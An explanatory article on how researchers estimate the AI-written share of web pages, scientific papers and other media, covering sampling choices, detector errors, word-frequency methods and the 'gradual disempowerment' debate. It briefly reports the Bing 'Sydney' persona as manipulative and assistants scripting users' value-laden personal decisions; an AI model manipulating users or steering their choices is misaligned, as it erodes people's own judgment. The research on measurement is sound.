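# Measuring the AI-generated share of text, media and scholarly output

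## What an AI-generated share measures

An AI-generated share (AI share) is the fraction of a defined set of works that an AI system wrote or helped to write. The works may be web pages, news articles, scientific papers or peer reviews. For text, the system is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes or edits text on request. Researchers have been estimating AI shares since OpenAI released its LLM chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Journals want the estimates so they can set rules for authors. Some writers on AI risk read them as a sign of cultural disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to steer the beliefs, practices, values and art of their own societies.

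Three studies found signs of AI writing in 12%, 57% and 77% of scientific papers published in 2025. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (Richard She, 2026) gives the lowest figure. It used Pangram, a commercial program that scores individual texts for signs of AI writing, and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of papers from 13 biomedical journals. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reached 77% by tracking words that LLMs favour in open-access biomedical papers. It also cites the 57% figure, which Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto calculated from the vocabulary of papers published by Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS.

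Estimates of the AI-generated share would differ even if no one made mistakes, because researchers have to decide which works to include, what makes up one unit, how much AI involvement is enough to count as AI-generated, and how much weight each work gets. Each decision changes the figure, sometimes severalfold.

### Four decisions behind a share

Age is the most important factor in choosing which works to measure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds a new batch of pages roughly every month. Their detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages. But many pages in the sample were older than ChatGPT and were very unlikely to contain AI writing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the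 share was over a third.

The 10% figure is a share of existing pages, and the figure of over a third is a share of new pages. The two shares can differ greatly. If a site has 900 old pages written by people and 100 new ones written by an LLM, AI accounts for a tenth of its existing pages and all of its new ones. The share of existing pages is a better guide to what a reader might come across, and the share of new pages is a better guide to what writers are doing now. New pages are also harder to sample. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset of the web. The figure of over a third therefore describes only dated pages. It also combines all those published since November 2022, so the share among the newest pages may well be higher.

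The measured share also depends on the languages, text lengths and countries in the sample. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. They estimate that in August 2026 an LLM had written or edited text on 32.8% of pages in English only, but on 17.0% of pages with no English, so a study of English pages doesn't represent the whole web. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text because detectors do poorly on short passages. Only 58% of the archive's page captures were long enough, and the count leaves out most standalone posts, comments and reviews. For papers in 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues put the share at 28% for first authors based in the UK and 85% for those in South Korea.

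The AI-generated share also depends on the unit counted, which can be a sentence, a passage, a document or a whole site. Suppose 100 papers have 20 passages each, and an LLM wrote exactly one passage in each paper. AI text then appears in 100% of the papers and 5% of the passages. Holzwarth and colleagues show this effect on real papers by applying one method to the same collection, divided in different ways.

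| Unit, papers from 2025 | Estimated share with signs of LLM use |
|---|---|
| Whole paper, without abstract | 77% |
| Abstract | 53% |
| Random 255-word passage | 36% |

In a longer text, the author has more chances to use an LLM, and there are more places where signs of its use can appear. Any study that counts a document if any part of it shows AI involvement will therefore find a higher share among long documents than among short ones.

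A work is AI-generated when an AI system wrote all or almost all of it, and AI-assisted when a person and a system made it together, which covers anything from light polishing to joint drafting. Many published shares combine the two. Visokay and colleagues, for example, use "AI-generated" for text that an LLM either produced or revised. The thresholds researchers use also vary. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) sorts books by whether they have no flagged passages, light AI text (up to 25% of passages flagged) or substantial AI text (more than 25%). In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues counted an article when it was more likely than not, according to their detector, that over 10% of the text was AI-generated.

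The share can depend heavily on where the line is drawn. Richard She found at least one flagged passage in 12.4% of papers, but only six of the 5,077, about one in a thousand, looked AI-generated from beginning to end. Where the line is drawn probably also explains some of the gap between his figure and the 77%. A paper enters Richard She's count only if some passage reads as an AI system's own prose, whereas changes in vocabulary can also reveal an LLM that only tidied up sentences. The unit explains little of the gap, since both studies count whole papers (Richard She left out the Methods sections). Wang Fang (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"), reports a complaint by Andrew Gray of University College London that current tools cannot tell a fully AI-written text from one whose grammar an AI system has polished. That is a little too sweeping,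 since some detectors have a separate category for edited text, but it is true of word counts.

Finally, an AI share depends on how works are weighted. Nearly every published share counts each work once, so a page that nobody opens counts as much as the front page of a newspaper. An attention-weighted share would count each work by how much people read, hear or watch it. Data on readership are scarce, and Visokay and colleagues use links as a stand-in. Their measure, PageRank, can be read as the share of time a surfer following links at random would spend on a site. The best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, hold 4.2% of the pages across the years they studied but get 30.2% of the surfer's time. The least connected, mostly small businesses and personal sites, hold 38.0% of the pages and get 21.3% of the time. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages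 in the best-connected group and 27.5% in the least connected, so weighting pages by the surfer's time must give a lower AI share than counting each page once. Real people do not click at random, so this is at best a rough guide to what they see.

### What a detector's errors do to a share

Even with all four decisions made, a detector can misclassify texts. Its sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written texts it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written texts it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical example, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% checks 1,000 texts, of which an LLM wrote 20.

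| | Texts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Human-written | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| All | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

The detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 texts correctly, but counting its flags gives an AI share of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. People wrote 49 of the 67 flagged texts. The count is too high because the collection has far more human text than AI text. The detector wrongly flags only 5% of the 980 human texts, but that is 49 texts, more than the 20 that AI wrote.

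If the LLM instead writes 500 of the 1,000 texts, the same detector flags 450 of those and 25 of the others, for a reported share of 47.5% against a true 50%. The estimate is now nearly accurate, although the detector's error rates have not changed. It is slightly low because the detector misses 50 AI texts and wrongly flags only 25 human ones. A larger sample would not correct the error in either case. With a million texts in the same proportions as the first example, the detector would still report about 6.7%.

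Wolfrath and colleagues ran a detector on 7,251 articles published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025, and it flagged 2.7% of them. But it also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in months before generative AI tools became popular, most of them probably by mistake, so an unknown part of the 2.7% must be mistakes too. In March 2025 alone, it flagged 11.3%, well above the rate in those earlier months.

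A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector, an open version of Pangram, to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from an LLM. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. It caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated texts in English but only 36.3% of those in other languages. Measuring these rates allowed them to correct their estimates.

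Another remedy is to use a very strict cut-off for flagging text. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, used one meant to wrongly flag only one human-written passage in 10,000, and applied it to one random proof from each sampled paper on the preprint site arXiv. The detector flagged 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, and 17.6% of those from August 2026. False positives can explain almost none of the later figure. A stricter cut-off also misses more AI text, so 17.6% is more likely to be too low than too high.

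### One text and many

The detector flagged 67 of the 1,000 texts in the table. Someone who knew both error rates could work out from that count that about 20 of the texts were AI-written, but not which 20. The same detector can therefore support a decent estimate for a collection and still be a poor basis for accusing any one author.

Pew Research Center researchers ran 62,370 pages through two versions of the detector Pangram. The two versions agreed on 96% of pages, but when most pages are human-written, two programs that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time anyway. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The two versions still produced reasonably similar overall shares of AI-generated pages. The researchers trust the trend across the web but warn against using the result for a single page to decide who wrote it.

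A detector's judgment of a passage can also depend on the surrounding text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials in which unchanged sentences moved from one category to another when the text around them changed. Pangram also rated an article 93% human although many of its passages were openly credited to ChatGPT. The article did contain a good deal of human writing, and a few trials cannot establish an error rate, but they do show why a percentage for one document deserves caution. Being flagged can have serious consequences for a writer. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

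### Three sources of evidence

Researchers can estimate an AI share by running a detector on each text and counting the texts it flags. In word-frequency studies, they instead test whether a whole collection contains more marker words than it would have without LLMs. Marker words, such as "delves", are words that LLMs use much more often than people did before 2023. Surveys and disclosures rely on what authors say about their use of AI.

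Holzwarth and colleagues found the word "these" in 50% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018–2022 trend. They attribute the extra 17 percentage points to LLMs, but no one can tell which abstracts make up the difference, because people often use the word too. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) had earlier used similar reasoning in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* to conclude that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

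The 33% is the weak point because nobody can observe how people would have written in 2025 had LLMs never existed, so every such estimate depends on a guess. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives a main estimate of 54% for 2025, assuming that marker words would have kept spreading at their earlier pace. Other assumptions about that background raise the estimate by as much as 26 percentage points, and analyzing hundreds of thousands of papers does not narrow the range.

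Asking authors avoids all of these problems, but they are reluctant to answer. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) searched the full texts of papers for the names of AI tools and for words such as "use" and "assist", then had to separate statements about writing from descriptions of AI in experiments. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that in that search, 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 (about 0.1%) disclosed the use of AI writing tools. Even these disclosures may be incomplete. The journal editor who blogs as telescoper writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) that in his experience authors who declare LLM use understate its extent. Far more people report using LLMs in surveys, where they don't have to attach the admission to a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher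 Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. However, that figure counts people rather than papers, so it would include someone who used an LLM on only one paper out of ten.

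## Three views of what a rising share means

People who accept the same estimates of the AI share still disagree about what they mean. Some writers on AI risk treat a rising share as a warning of cultural disempowerment. Others think it mostly reflects authors using a new writing tool, or publishers producing cheap text that hardly anyone wants. A third view is that the measurements can't support either conclusion, because detectors recognise a style of writing and can't determine who decided what to say. Many researchers hold parts of more than one view. Holzwarth and colleagues, for example, welcome LLMs as a way to overcome language barriers but warn that relying on them could make reasoning more uniform.

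### The share as a warning sign

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument behind the first view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. AI would only need to become a cheaper or better substitute for people in all three.

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices, values and works of art as competing for adoption. A recipe, a currency or a way of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps the people who adopt it. Other ideas spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion. So far, every idea has needed people to spread it.

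That dependence has protected people. Communities with useful practices tended to do well, and the practices spread with them. Practices that badly damaged a community tended to die out when it lost to its rivals. Harmful ideologies still have a long history, but their need for enough functioning believers put some limit on the damage. People also steer culture deliberately by teaching, criticising, moderating and making things themselves.

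Earlier technologies left ideas dependent on people. The printing press spread ideas faster, but people still had to write and read the books. AI could eventually do all of this work. It can already write essays and songs and discuss them with people, and Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to communicate more with each other. Ideas that no longer need people to spread are no longer subject to the limit this dependence imposed.

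What spreads might then depend partly on what AI systems can easily process and pass on. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small, but offer Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. Visokay and colleagues describe a similar loop across the whole web. Developers train LLMs on web pages, so as LLMs produce more of those pages, later models may write less like people and more like earlier models.

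AI could also make culture change faster, which would be risky even if human taste still decided what succeeded. An AI system could try out far more versions of a conspiracy theory or an addictive video than people could. Societies took decades to develop some resistance to spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they might not have that long to adapt to faster changes.

All of this can happen without anyone wanting it. AI offers patience, affection, tutoring and personalised entertainment to people who can't easily get them from other people. Once enough of social life runs through AI systems, people who avoid them are at a disadvantage. Governments could intervene, but a state that decides which AI-made culture its citizens may see gains a good deal of power over them, so intervention might weaken people's influence elsewhere.

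Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture might flourish more than ever and still become marginal. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures have little influence within the states they live in. AI would make most entertainment and educational material, though still for human audiences, and human creators would serve niche markets or give AI systems high-level direction. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this scenario is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would have less power to steer their culture away from harmful changes.

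In the absolute case, people no longer benefit from the culture around them. It might change too quickly for them to understand, or become so manipulative that it overrides their judgment. Ideologies hostile to people might even survive without human believers, because AI systems could sustain them.

A rising AI share is most directly relevant to the relative case, in which AI makes most of what people read and watch. It is much weaker evidence of the absolute case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment, requiring that surviving people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI does not necessarily lead to that outcome, and counting texts could not show that people have no realistic way to regain influence.

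The "dead internet" theory, which spread on web forums around 2021, resembles this argument but claims that bots and machine-made content have already replaced most human activity online. Its conspiratorial form holds that governments or companies arranged this to manipulate the public. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that requires no conspiracy and could take many years. As a claim about web text, the theory was also wrong when it appeared. When Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages archived between 2019 and 2021, it flagged two as AI-generated. That result does not cover fake accounts or automated traffic, which are a large part of what the theory's followers have in mind.

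To find out whether people are losing influence over culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring "the proportion of widely-consumed content created primarily by humans versus AI". They would also track how common and deep human-AI relationships become, and how the transmission of culture changes. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the same concern, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social life.

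The wording of the metric matters because most published shares measure something else. "Widely-consumed" excludes pages that nobody reads, and "created primarily by" excludes work that an LLM only polished. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, acknowledges the use of Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit it. A study that counts any AI assistance would include the paper in the AI share, while the paper's own metric would presumably count it as human work.

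### An index of human influence

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) turns the proposal into a formula. Sahoo uses the term for a process in which AI systems gradually displace people in making, choosing, passing on and contesting ideas, until people can no longer recognise that it has happened. Sahoo considers culture more dangerous than the economy or politics because someone who can't find work knows it, but people whose culture has changed what they want may be satisfied with the change. Public consultations, boycotts and elections rely on people noticing a loss, so Sahoo wants a measure that doesn't depend on complaints.

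The Cultural Human Influence Index has four parts, each running from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more human influence or, for the last part, more variety:

Index = (wP × production) + (wS × selection) + (wR × participation) + (wD × diversity)

The four weights add up to 1. Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies set them, arguing that experts alone would impose their own idea of which parts of culture matter.

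The production part is 1 minus an attention-weighted share. That share is the average, across domains such as news and music, of the proportion of reading, watching or listening time that people spend on AI-generated content, with each domain weighted by how much it matters to the community.

A hypothetical example shows how much the attention weighting matters. Suppose a country publishes 1,000 articles, half of them AI-generated, and readers spend 10,000 hours on the articles but only 1,000 of those hours on the AI-generated ones. If articles are the only domain, production scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Weighting all articles equally would give 0.5.

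| Part | What it measures | Invented observation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of attention going to work made by people | AI-generated articles get 10% of reading time | 0.9 |
| Selection | Share of curation decisions with meaningful human oversight, weighted by reach | People oversee 20% of choices in a feed with 60% of the reach, and 95% in newspapers with 40% | 0.5 |
| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with each other and not with AI | 8 hours in every 10 | 0.8 |
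| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture relative to human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1 | AI-made articles are 70% as varied | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the index is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.725. If production used the plain count of articles, the index would fall to 0.625. An assembly that gave selection half the total weight and split the rest evenly would get 0.65 instead of 0.725 from the same observations.

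Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is high when works are spread evenly over many categories (here languages, artistic traditions and sets of values) and low when most fall into a few. Sahoo counts human oversight of selection as meaningful only if someone has the authority to override an algorithm and demonstrably does so often enough.

The index would include an alarm that goes off if any one part falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. Regulators would then have to investigate, and the companies deploying the AI systems would have to make the case that nothing was wrong. Suppose the limit is five points and the AI-generated share of reading rises from 10% to 20% within a year. Production falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and sets off the alarm, although the index falls only from 0.725 to 0.70. Tracking the parts separately is sensible because an average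 can hide a steep fall in one of them.

In the example, the recommendation feed lowers the index more than the AI-generated articles do. By design, the AI share enters only one of the index's four parts, and selection is scored separately. Algorithms were choosing what people read long before LLMs could write it, so a country could score badly on selection even if people wrote every article. Sahoo leaves testing the framework on real data to future work. The data would be hard to get, because the participation part alone needs surveys and logs of how people use their devices.

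### The share as a useful tool or cheap supply

A high AI share looks less alarming if authors are still deciding what to say. Among biomedical papers from 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 37% of those from countries where most people speak English natively and in 72% of those from other countries. Many of the marker words, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable", are fairly advanced English. Before 2023, authors in the second group used these words much less often than those in the first, but by 2025 the two groups used them at nearly the same rate.

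That is roughly what one would expect if researchers were using LLMs to write the English that journals require. In surveys, researchers often report using LLMs to translate their drafts. Someone who designs an experiment, runs it and drafts the paper in Korean doesn't lose influence over science when an LLM translates the draft into English, and if anything gains some, because more people can read the work. Holzwarth and colleagues describe LLMs as a powerful tool for equity, and cite an argument that faster writing leaves scientists more time for research.

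The tool reading is compatible with even the highest estimates, because every paper in a field could show signs of LLM use while people still chose every question and drew every conclusion. But word frequencies can't show whether an LLM translated an argument or came up with it, and Holzwarth and colleagues worry about the second possibility. They point out that writing is closely tied to thinking, and that an author who only proofreads an LLM's draft may miss weak arguments. They also warn of invented citations, fraud and extra strain on peer review. The tool reading is therefore most convincing for translation and polishing.

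*In defense of slop* makes a different argument about the mass of AI text with no devoted author behind it, often called slop. When making something becomes cheaper, people make much more of it, and the average quality falls because they no longer need to reserve their effort for things worth the expense. The internet did this to publishing, and low-quality blogs were one result. On this account, AI's share of output can climb quickly just because an extra page costs almost nothing to produce, so a rising share is weak evidence of what people choose to read.

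In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits the effect of AI-generated misinformation. More supply, they argue, leads to more consumption only if the existing supply is scarce or people want more than they can find, and they see no evidence of either. False stories are already plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption. Unlike other users, its members seek out such stories, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan.

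The effect of false stories is also limited by attention, because people have to see a story for it to affect them, and AI does not give them more time to read. Simon, Altay and Mercier don't expect better-written falsehoods to change much either, because AI can also improve reliable news. The audience for reliable news is so much larger that AI would have to add 20 to 100 times as much to the appeal of misinformation as to that of reliable content to tip the balance.

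The 2024 elections were a rough test of the argument. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects of AI many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. They call getting seen the main bottleneck. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and AI can improve a video without making its source more trustworthy. A shaky phone recording shared by the BBC would have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary account. Simon and Altay also suggest that a flood of AI content could make people value authentic work more highly.

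Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*. They argue that AI lowers costs for people who spread disinformation but gives them no new abilities, because the hard part has always been distributing it. After the 2024 US campaign, they stood by their earlier prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, 2024).

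All of this work concerns misinformation or elections, and applying it to culture in general requires a further assumption. Most people don't want misinformation, but they do want recipes, travel tips, songs and bedtime stories. If AI supplies these more cheaply or tailors them better, demand will increase the audience for AI-generated work instead of limiting it. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, the longer Knight First Amendment Institute essay on which Kapoor and Narayanan based their post, makes the related argument that questionable uses by companies and ordinary people with no malicious intent deserve at least as much attention as malicious ones.

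Suppliers can also compete for attention. According to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a report from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, much AI content is made to grab attention, rank high in search results or exploit algorithmic trends. Some of it will presumably succeed. Visokay and colleagues note that the crawlable web is a main source of training text for LLMs, so even a page that nobody opens might influence what a chatbot later tells many people.

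The general point about attention holds despite these objections, and the first view already partly accepts it. Kulveit and colleagues ask about widely consumed content, and Sahoo weights by time spent. They and the sceptics disagree about two things that page counts can't settle: whether AI-generated work will win a large audience, and how it will affect that audience if it does.

### The share as a measure of style

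Both readings so far depend on the assumption that a measured AI share is the share of texts that AI wrote or helped write. But detectors measure this only indirectly, through patterns that tend to appear in LLM writing, and Visokay and colleagues point out that some people write with the same patterns.

Visokay and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between an indicator and the concept it stands for. An exam mark, for example, is an indicator of what a student knows. It can be off because the examiner added up the points wrong, or because the exam tested memory when the school wanted to measure understanding. Careful addition fixes only the first problem. The second is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the concept people use it for. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach have applied this idea to computer systems, and Visokay and colleagues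 apply it to detectors, where the indicator is the detector's score and the concept is authorship. They write that a flag "supports a much narrower claim than latent authorship".

One reason is that detectors work from different ideas of what AI involvement is. Some measure how predictable a text is to an LLM. Others learn from examples that people have labelled as human or AI. Readers who judge for themselves often rely on rules of thumb, such as treating frequent em dashes as a sign of AI. Visokay and colleagues used one detector of each of the first two kinds, and each caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts. Of 258 texts that people had written with LLMs, the detector trained on examples flagged 94% and the one based on predictability flagged 34%. The LLMs had typically produced about three-quarters of each text.

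Neither figure is the correct one until someone decides whether such texts ought to count, and better engineering cannot make that decision.

Holzwarth and colleagues warn that people who read a lot of LLM text may start to write like it, and they cite some evidence that this is already happening in speech. Other people now avoid words such as "delves" because readers associate them with LLMs. Imitation makes estimates of LLM use based on word counts too high, avoidance makes them too low, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct LLM editing, but they accept that their estimate of how people would have written without LLMs becomes less reliable with each year after 2022.

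Imitation is an awkward case for the first view. If a scientist picks up "delves" from reading LLM text and then uses it in a sentence written without AI, a word count wrongly attributes that sentence to AI. But the count still picks up a real change in the scientist's writing under AI's influence, which is the kind of cultural change Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Some critics simply doubt that detectors work. Holzwarth and colleagues prefer word frequencies partly because tests by Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) and by Lazebnik and Rosenfeld (2024) found various detectors inaccurate. Kapoor and Narayanan reject detection, watermarks and records of a file's origin as remedies for disinformation: "They won't work, and they solve a non-problem." These verdicts are two or three years old, and the best detectors have improved since. Kapoor and Narayanan were also discussing how to stop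 single items of disinformation, not how to estimate a total.

The stronger version of the third view would apply even to a perfect detector, one that always identified whether an LLM had produced a text's wording. Suppose a farmer dictates thirty years of experience with a difficult soil to a chatbot and publishes the tidy page it returns, while a marketing company that knows nothing about farming asks the same chatbot for a thousand pages on it. The detector would flag all of these pages. The wording doesn't reveal that a person decided what the farmer's page would say, while hardly anyone decided what the company's pages would say.

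Reassuring conclusions drawn from a low AI share have the same problem. A columnist might ask a chatbot for a topic, an opinion and an outline, then write every sentence by hand. A perfect detector would find no AI-generated text in the column, although AI had shaped it far more than it shaped the farmer's page. Neither a low AI share nor a high one can show whether people still control their culture.

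Inferring cultural influence from a detector's score takes three steps: from style to AI involvement, from involvement to authorship, and from authorship to influence. Statistics can help a lot with the first. Visokay and colleagues correct for their detectors' errors and estimate that between 22.9% and 24.4% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That range accounts for uncertainty about the error rates, but not for disagreement about whether an edited page should count or whether the page had any effect.

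Visokay and colleagues still publish such an estimate, and they argue from it that AI increasingly helps set the conventions of public writing. That is a claim about style, which their instruments measure, so the evidence supports it much better than it would support a claim about who controls the content.

### Where the views part

Five questions separate the three views, and evidence can help with all of them.

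- Can anyone recognise AI text? If detectors did no better than chance, their figures would be useless to everyone, and researchers would have to rely on word frequencies and on what authors admit. If detectors are good, the third view has to rest on the gap between style and authorship.
- Can researchers estimate a share despite the errors? That depends on whether error rates measured on test collections hold for ordinary web pages, papers and reviews, and for text from newer LLMs.
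- Does AI assistance count? Defenders of LLMs as a tool would leave out translation and polishing. Kulveit and colleagues count only work that AI primarily created, but they also say that AI subtly guides the people it assists, by suggesting phrases and influencing their taste. They list telling helpful assistance from harmful displacement among the open research problems.
- Does anyone read the output? If AI-generated work gets a tenth of the attention that its numbers suggest, the case for alarm is much weaker. If its share of attention catches up with its share of output, the argument about cheap supply loses most of its force.
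- Does it change people? Even widely read AI text might leave readers' beliefs and habits much as they were. AI might also change people without publishing anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values, and users who appeared to follow the scripts word for word. Those scripts would never turn up in a count of web pages or scientific papers.

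## Can a detector tell who wrote a text?

A detector works only from the finished text, without drafts, keystrokes or an account from the author, so it can only pick up differences in wording between what LLMs write and what people write. The two main kinds of detector do this either by measuring how predictable the text is or by learning from labelled examples.

### Predictability as a clue

An LLM writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Anyone can run the same calculation on an existing text and read off the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0.69 for a token with a 50% chance and 4.61 for one with a 1% chance. Averaging over all L tokens gives the text's log-perplexity:

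Log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ ln(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

LLMs mostly pick words to which other LLMs also assign high probabilities. People do this less often, so a low log-perplexity suggests that an LLM wrote the text.

Log-perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is a poor test on its own because an odd subject makes any text look surprising. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector has no access to the prompt, and capybaras rarely appear in texts about astrophysics. The passage's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for human writing, so a simple cut-off would have classified it as human-written.

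Their detector, Binoculars, allows for the subject by working out how much surprise to expect. It runs two closely related LLMs over the text. At each position it calculates how surprising one model's predictions are, on average, under the other model's probabilities. The average over the whole text is the log cross-perplexity. It is high where the text could continue in many ways and low where the next word is obvious. The final score is a ratio:

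Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

A score below 0.901 counts as AI. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Its words were unusual, but less unusual than expected from the two models' predictions. A text on a duller subject might have the same log-perplexity but a log cross-perplexity of only 2.1. It would score 1.05 and count as human.

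In tests by Hans and colleagues, the detector Binoculars identified over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It needs no examples of an LLM's writing to detect it, so it can in principle detect LLMs released after it was. But its score measures how predictable a text is, and human writing can be predictable too. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the AI range, because it appears so often in training data that LLMs have largely memorised it. Binoculars classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as AI-generated. They accept this, and describe the score as a measure of how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text.

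### Learning from labelled examples

Pangram Labs, a New York company, trains its detector on examples of human and AI writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the method. An LLM writes a counterpart to each human text, called a synthetic mirror, and a neural network learns to tell the originals from the mirrors. The pairing matters because if all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were essays, the network could do well by recognising reviews.

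The developers next run the trained network on many more human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags. They generate mirrors of those too, add the texts and their mirrors to the training set, and train the network again. This step, called hard negative mining, focuses training on the human writing most easily mistaken for an LLM's.

The network learns for itself which signs to use. Word frequency is one sign available to it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. A network can combine thousands of weaker patterns, which makes it hard to explain to an author why a passage got a high score.

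Pangram's open model belongs to a family called EditLens, which scores the degree of AI involvement in a text. To build it, Thai, Emi and colleagues (*EditLens*, 2025) took human texts from before LLMs were widely available and had LLMs either write counterparts to them or edit them. Each edit followed one of 303 instructions, ranging from "Fix any mistakes" to complete rewrites. They then measured how much each edit had changed the text. One of their measures represents the content of each version as a list of numbers and calculates the distance between the two lists. The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and grows with heavier editing.

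Finally, they trained an LLM to predict that distance from the edited version alone, since in real use nobody has the original. The model outputs a score from 0 to 1, which users divide into bands. The stylometric study, for example, treated scores below 0.16 as human-written, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated.

EditLens put about 90% of texts like those in its training set into the correct one of these three categories. On unfamiliar material, its macro-F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 for emails and to 0.850 for text from an LLM that Thai and colleagues had kept out of the training. These drops are modest, but new LLMs appear every few months, and people write many things besides reviews, stories, news and emails.

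### Is detection possible in principle?

Both methods rely on a gap between LLM writing and human writing, and developers train LLMs to imitate human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how well the best possible detector could do as the gap closes. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. They measure the gap by the total variation distance, or TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if LLMs and people write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. The bound is:

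AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector flags a set of texts, so its sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The right-hand side of the formula is the area under the line that plots this maximum sensitivity against false-positive rates from 0 to 1.

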